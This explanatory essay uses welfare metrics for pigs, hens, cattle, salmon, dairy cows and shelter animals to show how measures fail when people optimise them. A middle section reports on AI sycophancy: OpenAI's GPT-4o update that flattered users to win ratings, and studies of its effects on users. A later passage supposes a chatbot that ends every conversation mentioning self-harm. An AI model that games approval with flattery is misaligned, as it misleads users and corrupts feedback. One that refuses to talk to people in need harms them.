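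A randomized trial avoids this problem. *Can straw based enrichment treat tail biting in pigs?* summarises one with 1,624 pigs, in which researchers assigned pens to docked or undocked tails, straw or no straw, and different stocking densities. Trained observers looked for bleeding tails three times a week. According to *Phasing out pig tail docking in the EU*, docking cut the risk of injury more than fourfold, while 150 grams of straw per pig per day more than halved it. Undocked pigs with straw and 1.2 square metres each were at no greater risk than docked pigs with 0.72 square metres each and no straw.

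A farmer who defends docking has a good point, because bitten pigs suffer acute pain and are more prone to infection, and docking prevents more of this harm than straw alone. A farmer who stopped docking and changed nothing else would probably end up with more wounded pigs. But the trial also shows that changing the pen can protect pigs as well as docking does, though this requires straw and a lot more floor space.

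Docking itself causes acute pain, and the Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *Good Food Nation animal welfare indicators* notes that farmers need not provide an anaesthetic or pain relief for animals below certain ages. Docking can also lead to infection, and it removes part of a tail that pigs use to communicate. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how bad the pen is. The European Food Safety Authority estimates that around 3% of docked pigs are bitten, while the rate in undocked pigs is usually 6 to 10% but can reach 30%. At 30%, farmers would dock only about four pigs for each one they spare from being bitten.

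Those estimates for undocked pigs come from Finland, Sweden and Norway, which ban docking. A ranking of countries by tail wounds would therefore place these three below countries that dock, even if their pigs had better pens. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Phasing out pig tail docking in the EU* reports a survey across 24 EU countries in which respondents estimated that 67% of pigs received suitable material to root in. Respondents from the four countries that had stopped docking said almost all their pigs received it. Neither finding comes from inspections.

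Docking doesn't remove the sign altogether. *Save the pig tail* cites a study of 36,963 pigs, over 99% of them docked, in which 58.1% had detectable tail lesions but only 1% had severe ones. How much an inspector can learn about the pen therefore depends on how severe an injury must be to count. *Save the pig tail* also cites a study in which researchers found injured or shortened tails on about 7% of 15,068 pigs. Under the slaughterhouses' own criterion, which required at least half the tail to be missing, the figure would have been less than 2%.

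### Beak trimming

Hens in commercial flocks sometimes peck at each other's feathers and skin, and the pecking can turn into cannibalism. Farmers have trimmed beaks since 1937 to limit the damage, traditionally with a blade at about 750°C that cuts the beak and seals the wound. *Effects of beak-treatment styles on beak morphology and production performance* cites evidence that trimming reduces deaths from cannibalism by 35 to 45%. Trimming also reduces feed waste by 3 to 10 grams per bird each day, so farmers have a reason to do it even if they don't care about the birds' injuries.

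A hen's beak has nerve endings that sense pain, temperature and touch, and she uses it to eat, preen and build nests. *Welfare Consequences of Omitting Beak Trimming in Barn Layers* reports that trimming causes pain and loss of sensation, and makes it harder for hens to deal with parasites. *Understanding How Infrared Beak Treatment Affects the Beak Tissue* explains that the pain can become chronic and the cut nerves can form tangled growths called neuromas, depending on the bird's age and how much beak the blade removes.

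A newer method uses infrared light to damage the tissue under the beak's surface, and the tip falls off over one to two weeks. It leaves no open wound, and *Beyond the Spectrum*, a review of infrared technology in poultry farming, cites a study that found no neuromas afterwards. Some other studies report that treated chicks eat less and weigh less. Infrared treatment is probably better overall for birds that farmers would otherwise trim with a blade, but it also makes it easier to put off finding out why the birds peck.

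Farmers can reduce the feather pecking itself by giving chicks dark, sheltered places to rest, according to the Scottish Animal Welfare Commission. Other options include enrichment, different lighting and strains of hen that peck less, but few of them currently work as well as beak trimming. Several European countries, including Norway and Sweden, have banned trimming anyway.

Both practices are intermediary interventions, like the painkiller on the dairy farm. Docking seems to make biting less likely, while trimming mainly makes each peck less damaging. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, such an intervention makes the measure unrelated to the goal, but here some relation remains because being wounded is itself bad for an animal. A lower wound count after docking is therefore an improvement in that part of the pigs' welfare, but it is a mistake to infer that conditions in the pen have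 improved as much.

### Cattle that cannot bellow

Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, designed a welfare audit for slaughter plants that includes counting how many cattle moo or bellow. The evidence for this measure is good. *The feasibility of using vocalization scoring as an indicator of poor welfare* (Grandin, 1998) covers 1,125 cattle in six commercial plants. Of the 112 that vocalized, all but two did so immediately after something unpleasant, such as an electric prod, a slip, a failed stun or a restraint that squeezed too hard. Two plants were prodding 90% and 76% of their cattle. When they stopped the excessive prodding, the share that vocalized fell from 32% to 12% in one and from 12% to 3% in the other.

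Changes to equipment helped too. Some plants lit a dark entrance or added a false floor so that cattle wouldn't balk at an apparent drop, and one reduced the pressure of a neck restraint. *Cattle vocalizations are associated with handling and equipment problems* reports that the average share of cattle vocalizing fell from 12.8% to 0.8% across five such plants.

McDonald's and Wendy's have audited their suppliers since 1999, and they drop plants that don't improve. To pass, a plant must meet limits on five measures. One limit is that no more than 3% of cattle may vocalize, or 5% if the plant uses a head holder. Grandin (2012) reports in *Developing measures to audit welfare of cattle and pigs at slaughter* that three of seven beef plants met the vocalization limit in 1996, and 31 of 32 did in 2010.

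This is close to the test Browning and Veit's argument needed, a scheme that rewards the same few measures for about ten years. The evidence is limited because the 1996 baseline is tiny, the audit's designer is reporting on its success, and dropping bad plants raises the pass rate without helping any cattle in them. But the changes to prodding and equipment show why the measure could stay reliable under so much pressure, since the obvious ways to quiet cattle were to stop hurting and frightening them.

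Electrical immobilization is a way to quiet them that does neither. It passes a small current through the body, which paralyses the muscles but leaves the animal conscious. (Electric stunning, which makes the animal unconscious, sends a much larger current through the brain.) The Australian Veterinary Association describes an immobilized animal as fully conscious, with overstrained muscles and laboured or suspended breathing. The causal path in the audit is

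rough handling → distress → bellowing → score.

Paralysed cattle cannot bellow, so a plant that immobilized all its cattle could get a perfect vocalization score however much they suffered. Grandin's guidelines for the American Meat Institute state that nobody can score vocalization in a paralysed animal, and they forbid plants from immobilizing conscious animals.

Silencing a cow is the only one of the three cases in which people act on the metric alone. Docking and trimming prevent wounds, but silencing a cow doesn't prevent anything that hurts her. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. In their model, it leaves everything else unchanged, but this case is worse because the electric current also distresses the cow.

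Researchers have to measure something that the paralysis doesn't affect to find out how much a silent animal minds. Pascoe and McDonell (1986), in *The noxious effects of electroimmobilization in adult Holstein cows*, trained ten cows to walk into stocks. They recorded the cows' heart rates and how long they took to walk the last ten metres, since a cow that found the procedure unpleasant should be slower to go back. Pascoe (1986), in *Humaneness of an electro-immobilization unit for cattle*, compared cows given a high or low current with control animals. Grandin cites Pascoe's experiment among several that found immobilization highly aversive.

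Changes to an audit's rules can also make it less sensitive. *Auditing and Scoring of Vocalization of Cattle and Pigs at Slaughter Plants* (Grandin, 2020) describes counting vocalizations in the crowd pen, the single-file chute and the stunning box. Under the Meat Institute's *Meat Industry Animal Welfare Audit* (2026), auditors score cattle for vocalization only when the animals are fully inside the restrainer or stunning box. They also ignore vocalizations caused by electric prods, because they count prod use separately.

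The Meat Institute says it changed cattle scoring to match pig scoring, and it is reasonable not to penalise a plant twice for one prod. But prodding was associated with 72 of the 112 vocalizations in Grandin's 1998 paper, so the new rules will probably give lower vocalization scores for the same treatment. The separate count of prod use records only whether a prod touched the animal, so a plant that prods 14% of its cattle now gets an "acceptable" mark for prod use whether all of those animals bellow or none do.

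Reducing the prod count to zero might not help either. Grandin explains that one reason the limit is not stricter is that workers who try to stop using prods at the entrance to the stunning box start abusing animals with other tools.

### How an answer can raise a rating without helping

People usually rate a chatbot's answer before acting on it, so praise and agreement can raise the rating just by making the advice seem better.

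Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 30% of answers that neither help nor agree with them. Helping and agreeing each raise that rate by 30 percentage points. If half of a chatbot's answers help and 40% agree with the user, its approval rate is 30 + 15 + 12 = 57%. After an update, every answer agrees with the user but only 40% help. Approval rises to 30 + 12 + 30 = 72%, although the chatbot has become less useful.

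Researchers call this kind of flattery and excessive agreement *sycophancy*. Like docking, it acts on an intermediary, in this case how the user feels about the answer. And as with docking, some of the benefit is real, since reassurance can do a frightened person good. Hiding the thumbs-down button would be closer to paralysing the cow. (Models that learn to manipulate their raters are an adversarial problem.)

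An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, failed in this way. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that it believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update changed several things at once, this account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

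Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. That test measured whether people liked the model, so it couldn't detect a problem that made them like it too much. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

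In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the effects on users. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a conflict and imagined themselves in it. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

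People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version, even though it made people less inclined to apologise.

The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, not whether they ever apologised. Some participants may also have been right about their conflicts, so the chatbot may have been right to agree with them. Part of the difference may also come from the less agreeable chatbot used for comparison persuading people to make up. These limitations don't affect the finding on ratings, which shows that people can prefer the answers that leave them less willing to make up.

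*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for political beliefs. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people enjoyed these conversations more than ones with a chatbot that challenged them. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove the enjoyment. This suggests that a chatbot could acknowledge people's feelings and still give them both sides, much as giving pigs straw reduces tail biting without the need to cut their tails.

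Anthropic has looked for similar problems in ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search about 1.5 million conversations for ones that could be *disempowering*, meaning that they could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000.

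Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. But ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that someone had actually adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its advice, for instance by sending a message it had written and regretting it. Ratings stayed high when there were signs that people had adopted false beliefs.

The obvious explanation is that people know something went wrong when they regret a message, but not when they believe something false. If so, asking them again later would catch some bad advice but much less misinformation. The study is also limited because an AI model classified the conversations and the people who rate them may not be typical. Nor can it show that the chatbot caused the false beliefs, because someone may already believe a conspiracy theory and give a high rating to anything that supports it.

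### Leaving the sign in place

The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission proposes recording tail docking at slaughter, and it too sees full, unbitten tails as a possible sign of good housing. A farmer who leaves tails on gives up the easiest way to prevent tail wounds, and undocked pigs in a barren pen are worse off than docked ones, so the remedy works only if the farmer improves the pen.

For a chatbot, complaints and low ratings are the closest equivalent to bitten tails. A developer that trains its model to avoid thumbs-down ratings will teach it to avoid whatever provokes them, including both mistakes and unwelcome truths. The developer could instead keep some of these ratings out of training and have people investigate them. Grandin requires auditors to write down *why* each animal vocalized. Reviewers could likewise record whether a low rating followed a false answer, a needless refusal,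 a rude tone or a correct answer the user disliked. The first three call for repairs, but the last usually doesn't. If a model stops getting low ratings for correct answers, it may have started telling users what they want to hear.

To check for this, the developer could keep a set of prompts for which a good answer should disappoint the user, such as a request for feedback on a business plan that will obviously lose money. If ratings for these answers jump after an update, someone should read the answers before treating the jump as an improvement. A check like this might have caught the GPT-4o problem before release.

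Low ratings are harder to interpret than tail wounds, though. Most users never rate anything, and those who quit in disgust may do so without leaving a rating. People also complain about prices, outages and answers they misread. Grandin could treat a bellow as a sign of distress because 110 of the 112 cattle that vocalized had just had something bad happen to them. A developer would need to check in the same way how many of a few hundred thumbs-down ratings followed an answer that was actually bad.

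## Lice limits and mortality targets in Norwegian salmon farming

Salmon farmers in Norway count lice on their fish largely to protect the wild salmon that migrate past the farms, whereas inspectors count tail wounds to learn about the pigs that have them. Norway has strictly enforced limits on lice counts for years and is now considering a second measure, mortality.

Salmon lice are small parasitic crustaceans that live on the skin of salmon. Large numbers of them can badly wound a fish. Farms keep salmon in open net pens, so louse larvae drift out and infest wild salmon, whose populations are already under strain.

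### What the limit covers

*Trends in de-lousing of Norwegian farmed salmon from 2000–2019* (Jensen, Horsberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how the lice limit developed. In 2008, farms had to treat their fish if they found more than 0.5 adult female lice per fish. Since 2013, they have had to act before the count reaches 0.2 in spring or 0.5 the rest of the year. Farms count lice every week, or every two weeks when the water is colder than 4 °C.

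Adult females matter because they produce the larvae. But what threatens a wild salmon is the total number of larvae in the water, which is roughly

farmed fish × adult females per fish × larvae per female.

The limit applies only to the number of adult female lice per fish. An average site held about 800,000 salmon in 2025, so it could have 160,000 adult female lice without exceeding the spring limit. A site with twice as many fish could have twice as many lice, and each louse produces more larvae in warmer water. The Norwegian Veterinary Institute's annual review, *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025* (Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen et al., 2026), estimates that farms in ten of the country's thirteen production areas released more larvae in spring 2025 than in spring 2024.

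A second rule, the *traffic light system*, comes closer to the goal. The government rates each production area by the estimated share of young wild salmon that lice kill on their way to sea. An area is yellow if the estimate is 10 to 30%, green if it is lower and red if it is higher. Farms in green areas may grow, while those in red areas may have to cut production. Farmers therefore have an interest in low lice numbers across their whole area, in addition to having to comply with the lice limit.

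For a long time farmers controlled lice with medicines. In 2015, the peak year, they treated 5.7 tonnes of fish for every tonne they harvested, so the average fish received more than five treatments. Lice were already becoming resistant, and no new type of medicine had come onto the market since 1999. By 2017, farms were using non-medicinal treatments more often than medicines.

### Thirty seconds in warm water

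One of the main replacements is thermal delousing. A vet or fish health biologist has to judge whether the fish are fit enough before prescribing it. Workers then crowd the salmon in the pen and pump them into a treatment system that holds them in water at 28 to 34 °C for up to 30 seconds, which makes the lice let go. The temperatures that remove lice best are also the worst for the fish. The prescription is an imperfect safeguard, because one in three fish health workers in a 2025 survey worried about losing assignments if they disagreed with farmers about the need to delouse.

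The heat removes only the larger lice. Younger ones stay on the fish and can mature within weeks in a warm sea, so the farm may soon have to treat again. Only adult females count towards the limit, so a count taken straight after treatment can be very low even if the fish still carry many young lice. This is a small causal Goodhart effect, since the treatment lowers the count by more than it lowers the number of lice that will soon release larvae.

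Critics of earlier experiments on thermal delousing said researchers had used small fish or heated them by more than farms do. *Warm water treatment increased mortality risk in salmon* (Bui, Madaro and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested salmon of about two kilograms that were living at 14 °C. The researchers divided 600 fish among five tanks. Four of the tanks held 30 fish from each of four groups, which spent 30 seconds in water at 14, 27, 30 or 33 °C. The researchers left the fish in the fifth tank alone.

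The researchers planned three treatments two weeks apart, but so many fish died after the first that they cancelled the second and waited four weeks before treating the survivors again. Mortality rose with temperature, and none of the undisturbed fish died. Eye damage was also more common in the groups treated with warm water.

The groups shared tanks and went through the same handling, so the differences between them are good evidence that heat itself adds to the risk. The comparison with the undisturbed fish is weaker, because those fish were kept in a separate tank. The researchers also moved fish with hand nets instead of pumps, and had no routine for determining why fish died. They hadn't expected to need one, since an earlier experiment at 34 °C had found injuries and slower growth but no significant rise in deaths. It is therefore still uncertain how many salmon the heat kills on a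 commercial farm.

In 2019, the Norwegian Food Safety Authority warned that it would ban thermal delousing within two years unless new evidence showed that the fish fared better. It postponed the decision in 2021, and Moldal and colleagues report that it never introduced the ban.

### Brushes and water jets

Since 2023, farms have used mechanical delousing, which removes lice with brushes or water jets, more often than thermal delousing. In *Classification of Post‐Delousing Mortality in Farmed Atlantic Salmon*, Ringstad, Stormoen and colleagues (2025) examined 453 dead fish from three pens between the day before mechanical delousing and 13 days after it. They attributed 79% of the deaths to injury. Roughly a quarter of the dead fish examined on the first visit after treatment had bleeding in or around the brain.

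Injuries still accounted for about half of the deaths that the researchers examined 11 to 13 days after treatment. Companies typically blame delousing only for deaths in the first one to five days, and the farmers' records attributed a smaller share of deaths to injury than the examinations did. However, the examinations were not blind, and in 28% of cases the recorded cause was only the most likely of several possible causes.

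The three pens lost between 0.3% and 0.7% of their fish over the two weeks, so a single treatment of fairly healthy salmon may kill few of them. But these fish had already been deloused three or four times in less than a year at sea.

### More treatments and fewer deaths

In 2025, Norwegian salmon farms reported 3,918 treatment weeks of non-medicinal delousing, the most ever and 24% more than in 2024. (A treatment week is a week in which a site treats at least some of its pens.) Estimated annual mortality among salmon at sea fell that year, although more delousing should mean more deaths if delousing harms the fish. It was 14.2%, the lowest in at least five years, down from 15.4% in 2024 and 16.7% in 2023. Slaughterhouses also graded more of the salmon as top quality.

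The same pattern appears in production area 6, in central Norway. The area had the steepest rise in delousing in 2025, to about 12 treatment weeks per site, and its mortality fell from 22.3% to 14.6%.

One explanation is that fewer salmon died from other causes. Nearly all the salmon that went to sea in 2025 had received a new vaccine against the main bacterium that causes winter ulcers, and that disease's share of recorded deaths fell from 13% to about 4%. Jellyfish killed many salmon in 2024 but few in 2025. Delousing may also have become somewhat gentler. In a survey of fish health workers and inspectors, the share who said thermal delousing, when used alone, was usually done at 33 or 34 °C fell from 41% to 33%.

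Records of why salmon died suggest that injuries killed more fish in 2025 than in 2024, even though total deaths fell by 3 million. About half of Norway's salmon sites share these records, which show injuries rising from 26.6% of deaths to 33.5%. If those shares held for the whole country, deaths from injury rose from about 15 million to 18 million. This is a rough estimate, because sites share their data voluntarily, the category includes injuries from handling other than delousing, and the share of deaths with no known cause also rose.

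Other evidence links delousing with harm. Farms at sea reported 1,488 serious welfare incidents in 2025, 44% of which involved non-medicinal delousing. Survey respondents ranked delousing injuries second among the health problems of salmon at sea, behind gill disease and well ahead of the wounds that lice cause. That ranking doesn't show that farmed salmon would be better off without delousing, since lice may cause few wounds because farms keep removing them.

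The fall in mortality therefore contradicts the claim that the lice limit makes life steadily worse for farmed salmon. But it doesn't show that the treatments are harmless, because better vaccines and fewer jellyfish can lower total mortality even while treatment injuries increase.

### Mortality as the next target

The Norwegian government wants to reduce mortality to around 5% for all farmed fish. In 2025, it proposed a levy linked to mortality, and quotas for the release of louse larvae to replace the limits on how much fish a farm may hold. A majority in parliament supported the general direction but postponed the most far-reaching measures until after further studies. The levy was therefore still a proposal when Moldal and colleagues published their report in spring 2026.

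The target is ambitious. Fewer than 6% of the production cycles plotted in the report for 2021 to 2025 had mortality below 5% from sea transfer to harvest.

The official mortality figure comes from farms' monthly reports. For each site, analysts divide the number of dead fish by the average number alive that month. They average these rates across sites, add up the twelve monthly averages and convert the total into an annual risk of dying. With the usual conversion, 1 − e^(−total), an average rate of 1.28% a month gives a total of 0.154 and an annual risk of 14.2%.

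Mortality is a better welfare measure than milk yield or growth. Most fish that die before harvest have been in poor health for some time, and survey respondents tend to rank the same problems highly as causes of death and of poor welfare. But a salmon with damaged eyes that lives until slaughter counts as a success by this measure, and the institute warns that mortality doesn't capture non-fatal disease, lasting impairment or poor welfare that the fish survives.

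Mortality at sea can also fall because farms change where or when fish die. Many farms now keep young salmon on land for longer, so the fish spend less of their vulnerable early period at sea. Sea mortality might then fall even if just as many fish die over the whole life cycle. Salmon are also more likely to die as they approach harvest weight, so slaughtering them earlier would reduce recorded mortality.

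Some farms bring slaughter boats alongside the pens during delousing to kill fish too weak to survive it. A quick death may well be better for the fish than a slow one. But the practice can hide deaths that the treatment caused, and it may make farms more willing to delouse weak fish. Moldal and colleagues want farms to report how many fish they slaughter this way.

An obvious measure to use alongside mortality is the quality of fish at slaughter, because wounds and deformities lower a salmon's grade. Until August 2025, slaughterhouses also reported the main reason for downgrading fish. The Food Safety Authority's new form has no option for this, so from 2026 there will probably be little information on whether downgraded salmon were wounded, diseased or merely sexually mature.

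### Fish lost for "other" reasons

Farms report losses at sea as dead, discarded at slaughter, escaped or "other". Only fish reported as dead count towards official mortality, so a dead fish recorded as "other" is subtracted from the living stock but left out of the mortality figure.

| Salmon | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as dead at sea (millions) | 54.1 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Lost at sea for "other" reasons (millions) | 3.4 | about 10 | about 10 |
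| Dead or culled in hatcheries (millions) | 33.4 | 46.3 | 43.3 |
| Estimated annual mortality at sea | 15.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |

The "other" category stayed about level between 2024 and 2025, so it can't explain the latest fall in mortality. The comparison with 2021 is much less secure because the category has grown since then. Moldal and colleagues say this growth may mean that farms now record some fish as "other" that they once would have recorded as dead. If all the extra fish in the category were such deaths, and they were spread across farms in the same way as the recorded deaths, mortality in 2025 would have been about 15.8%, and there would have been no improvement since 2021.

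That is the worst case, but there are innocent explanations. When a disease outbreak forces a farm to remove its fish, it may record them as either dead or "other". Production area 9, in the north, had six confirmed outbreaks of infectious salmon anaemia, a viral disease, in 2025, and "other" made up 40% of its losses. The area's recorded mortality also rose by about seven percentage points, so its farms' records still showed a bad year.

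Production area 3, in western Norway, provides the best evidence of real progress. Salmon mortality there fell from 25.7% in 2023 to 15.2% in 2025, with no increase in "other" losses. The area also has the highest density of farmed fish in the country and is one of the two areas that the traffic light system has affected most.

The institute concludes that the loss categories may need review. Reviewing them before introducing a levy would be sensible, because the way a farm classified ambiguous losses would then affect how much it paid. Deliberate reclassification is an adversarial problem. A levy on deaths at sea alone would also give farms a reason to keep fish on land for longer, whether or not more of them survived. Hatchery losses rose by nearly 30% between 2021 and 2025, while the number of young salmon sent to sea rose by only 6%.

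### A failed proxy or a side effect

The regulator set the lice limit mainly to protect wild salmon, and never meant it to represent the welfare of farmed ones. The harm from delousing is therefore not a Goodhart effect, although it resembles one because farmers met the limit and animals suffered.

Imagining a perfect measure helps to distinguish the two kinds of failure. If a slaughterhouse paralyses its cattle so that they can't bellow, an auditor who could measure distress directly would still detect it. Bellowing has failed as a proxy for distress, and a better proxy would help. If Norwegian inspectors could count every louse and larva without error, farms would still have to remove the lice, and their salmon would still go through the pumps, brushes and warm water. The harm to the salmon is a *side effect*, meaning harm that a rule causes to something it wasn't designed to measure.

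The lice count has ordinary weaknesses as a proxy for the safety of wild salmon. It ignores the number of fish on the farm, and treatment can lower it without removing the young lice. Larva quotas might fix both problems, but they would not help the farmed salmon, and could worsen their welfare if the quotas led farms to delouse more often.

Lice control also harms *cleaner fish*, such as lumpfish and wrasse, which some farms stock in their pens to eat lice off the salmon. In 2025 farms put out about 19 million of them and recorded 12.7 million as dead. That figure overstates natural deaths because it includes cleaner fish that workers removed during delousing or harvest, but the institute still considers their mortality too high.

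The distinction may depend on how the regulator words its goal. If the goal is "sustainable salmon farming", and that includes decent lives for farmed fish, then a low lice count is a bad proxy for it. Norway's Animal Welfare Act gives farmed fish a right to good welfare, so the state can't disregard their suffering. But even under this broader goal, a more accurate lice count wouldn't help, because the state has two conflicting goals and allocates growth based on a measure of only one.

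Under a special scheme, farms can apply to expand in yellow areas or avoid production cuts in red ones if they meet strict conditions on lice. Until September 2023, these conditions set no limit on non-medicinal treatments. They now allow up to six per fish, although no public evidence shows that salmon tolerate that many acceptably. In production areas 3 and 4, the 42 sites that received exemptions in 2025 had deloused less than their neighbours (3.8 treatment weeks a year compared with 6.1). Yet some qualified despite average mortality of up to 4% a month, a rate that would kill more than a third of the fish in a year.

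### When only one harm has a limit

Unlike a bonus for a high score, a limit on a measured harm affects the farmer mainly when that harm is hard to keep down. A farm can meet a lice limit easily in a cold year, when there are few lice, but in a warm year lice multiply, and the farm may have to treat its fish again before they have recovered from the last treatment. The unmeasured harm from treatment is therefore likely to be greatest when conditions are already bad, and an average over several years can hide it.

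The remedy is to measure the harm that delousing causes as well as the harm it prevents. Moldal and colleagues suggest that before a site may expand, it should have to pass a welfare check covering survival, the effects of delousing, reported incidents and slaughter quality. Some of the fish health workers and inspectors they surveyed would go further. One proposal would require a site to keep fewer fish if it needs more than, say, three non-medicinal treatments and one medicinal one.

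With limits on both lice and treatments, a farm with too many lice can no longer rely solely on treatments that harm its fish. It has to keep fewer fish or invest in something like submerged pens, which hold salmon below the surface layer where most louse larvae are found. Survey respondents with experience of such pens largely agreed that they reduce delousing. The pens also cost more and are harder to run, which helps explain why not all farms adopted them when the lice limit was the only constraint.

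A similar problem could arise if a regulator limited how often chatbots may give dangerous advice about self-harm. The easiest way to comply might be to end every conversation in which someone mentions self-harm. The measured drop in dangerous advice would be real, but people who wanted to talk to someone late at night would be cut off. Measuring dangerous advice more accurately wouldn't help them. The regulator would also have to count how many people the chatbots cut off, and ask some of them whether they found help elsewhere.

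## Adversarial failure: when those who are scored control the score

The people scored by a welfare measure often supply its data. Norwegian salmon farmers, for example, decide whether to record a lost fish as dead or "other". The adversary in adversarial Goodhart is therefore the farmer, not the animal. A low cell count in milk benefits the farmer who sells the milk but does nothing for the cow.

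An adversary here is anyone who has their own aims and can change the score. They need not be cheating, and may be obeying the rules or even following expert advice. It is usually easy to show that people could raise a score without helping the animals, harder to show that they do, and harder still to show that they intend to mislead anyone.

### Milk that never reaches the tank

Mastitis is painful, but many infected cows give milk that looks normal. An infection draws white blood cells into the udder and some end up in the milk, so laboratories look for mastitis by counting these *somatic cells*. According to the National Mastitis Council's fact sheet *The Value and Use of Dairy Herd Improvement Somatic Cell Count* (2023), normal milk nearly always has fewer than 200,000 cells per millilitre.

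Buyers and regulators usually test the bulk tank, which holds the herd's mixed milk until collection. *Associations between on-farm factors and bulk tank SCC on Irish dairy farms* gives the EU limit as 400,000 somatic cells per millilitre, averaged over three months. In Ireland, a farm that stays at or above the limit for six months in a row loses its milk collection. LSU AgCenter's *Using DHI SCC to Manage Bulk Tank Somatic Cell Counts* gives the American limit as 750,000. Many countries also reward low counts or penalise high ones, according to *Herd level approach to high bulk milk somatic cell count problems* (2013).

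The farmer decides whose milk goes into the tank. In a hypothetical herd of 100 cows that all give the same amount of milk, 80 cows have somatic cell counts of 100,000, 15 have 400,000 and 5 have 6 million. The tank's count is the average, 440,000, which exceeds the EU limit. If the farmer leaves out the milk from the five worst cows, the count falls to about 147,000 and the farm may earn a bonus. Twenty cows still have high counts, and most of them probably have infected udders.

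Farmers do this openly. NMC says producers frequently keep problem cows' milk out of the tank now that bonuses are common. Leaving out the milk of a few cows can cut the count by half or more, which is often sufficient to earn a premium. March, Toma and colleagues surveyed 43 Scottish dairy farms in *Food Waste in Primary Production* (2019), and 23% reported excluding milk with a high count. *An economic analysis of high milk somatic cell counts in dairy cattle*, a study from Chiang Mai, Thailand, says farmers usually screen their milk and discard what is unsuitable.

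None of this is deceitful. Farmers have to discard milk from cows on antibiotics anyway, and keeping bad milk out of the tank serves the limit's purpose, which is to protect the milk supply. The count fails only when somebody uses it to judge the cows. *A pathogen-specific approach towards udder health management in dairy herds* warns against doing so for this reason. It also warns that a count below 100,000 may mean a greater risk of mastitis from coliform bacteria, so a lower count isn't always better, even when no milk has been kept out of the tank.

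The Scottish survey doesn't report how far each farm's count fell, so it is unclear how much withholding distorts the figures. But withheld milk is lost income, according to LSU AgCenter, so a farmer with infections in a third of the herd can't discard a third of the milk for long. Infected cows also produce less. NMC estimates that a herd with a tank count of 500,000 loses 6% of its milk production, and one with a count of a million loses 18%. Farmers therefore have good reason to prevent mastitis even without a bonus.

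The obvious fix is to test each cow, which many farms already do monthly. NMC suggests that more than 90% of a herd should have counts below about 283,000. With only 80% of its cows below that level, the invented herd would fail whether or not the farmer withheld any milk. A farmer could still leave a cow out of the test, but a missing cow is easier to notice than missing milk.

### Shelters and the animals they turn away

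An animal shelter's *live release rate* is the share of departing animals that leave alive, through adoption, return to an owner or transfer to another organisation. Suppose 1,000 animals leave a shelter in a year, 800 of them alive, for a rate of 80%. The next year, the shelter turns away 150 animals that look hard to place. If it had admitted them, 50 would have found homes and the staff would have put down the other 100. The rate rises to 750 out of 850, or 88%, although the shelter has found homes for 50 fewer animals.

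Relabelling can have the same effect. Some versions of the rate leave out animals whose owners asked the shelter to put them down. If the original shelter records 100 of its 200 deaths this way, its rate becomes 800 out of 900, or 89%, without any change in what happened to the animals.

Some shelters openly limit how many animals they take, and they may have good reasons, since crowding spreads disease and a waiting list gives owners time to find another home. Relabelling is only a suspicion here, because the arithmetic shows how a shelter could raise its rate but not that any shelter has. To test the suspicion, someone would have to check whether recorded owner requests jump after a shelter adopts a target, and ask the owners whether they made them. A shelter that turns animals away should also follow up on a sample of them, because the live release rate doesn't record where they went.

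### Farm records and the care behind them

Inspectors can't watch a farmer look after animals all year, so they read the records. For *Paperwork and the decoupling of audit and animal welfare* (2016), Escobar and Demeritt interviewed 25 pig and dairy farmers and six inspectors in England, and visited 16 farms to see how farmers kept records of deaths and medicines and what they did with their written health plans.

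One inspector described a medicine book with entries for many different dates, all in the same silver pen. The inspector was sure that the farmer had written it up the day before the visit, but allowed that he might have copied the entries from other bits of paper rather than made them up.

Escobar and Demeritt found no evidence of systematic gaming. The usual penalty for bad records was 3% of a farm's subsidy, and random inspections reached barely 1% of farms, so farmers had little reason to forge good ones. But the farmers they interviewed had volunteered through industry bodies, and any who invented entries would be unlikely to admit it.

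The study does document mismatches between records and care that arose without anyone trying to deceive. Sometimes farmers don't follow the rule. For instance, they might keep receipts for carcass disposal but not the required note of when they found each death. Escobar and Demeritt, borrowing the term, call this *policy-practice decoupling*. In *means-ends decoupling*, people follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose. The UK's farming ministry, Defra, spent nearly £3 million promoting health plans, yet none of the 25 farmers saw any practical use for them, and one had to ask the farm manager what the plan was.

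Inspectors nevertheless count a plan in the farmer's favour. One said that even if 30% of the animals are lame, the plan is evidence that the farmer is doing something about it. Records can also make care look worse than it is. Another inspector said that the only way to know whether a farmer is doing a good job is to see a lot of treatments in the book. By that standard, a farmer who treats every sick cow but records nothing looks neglectful, and so might a farmer whose cows rarely get sick.

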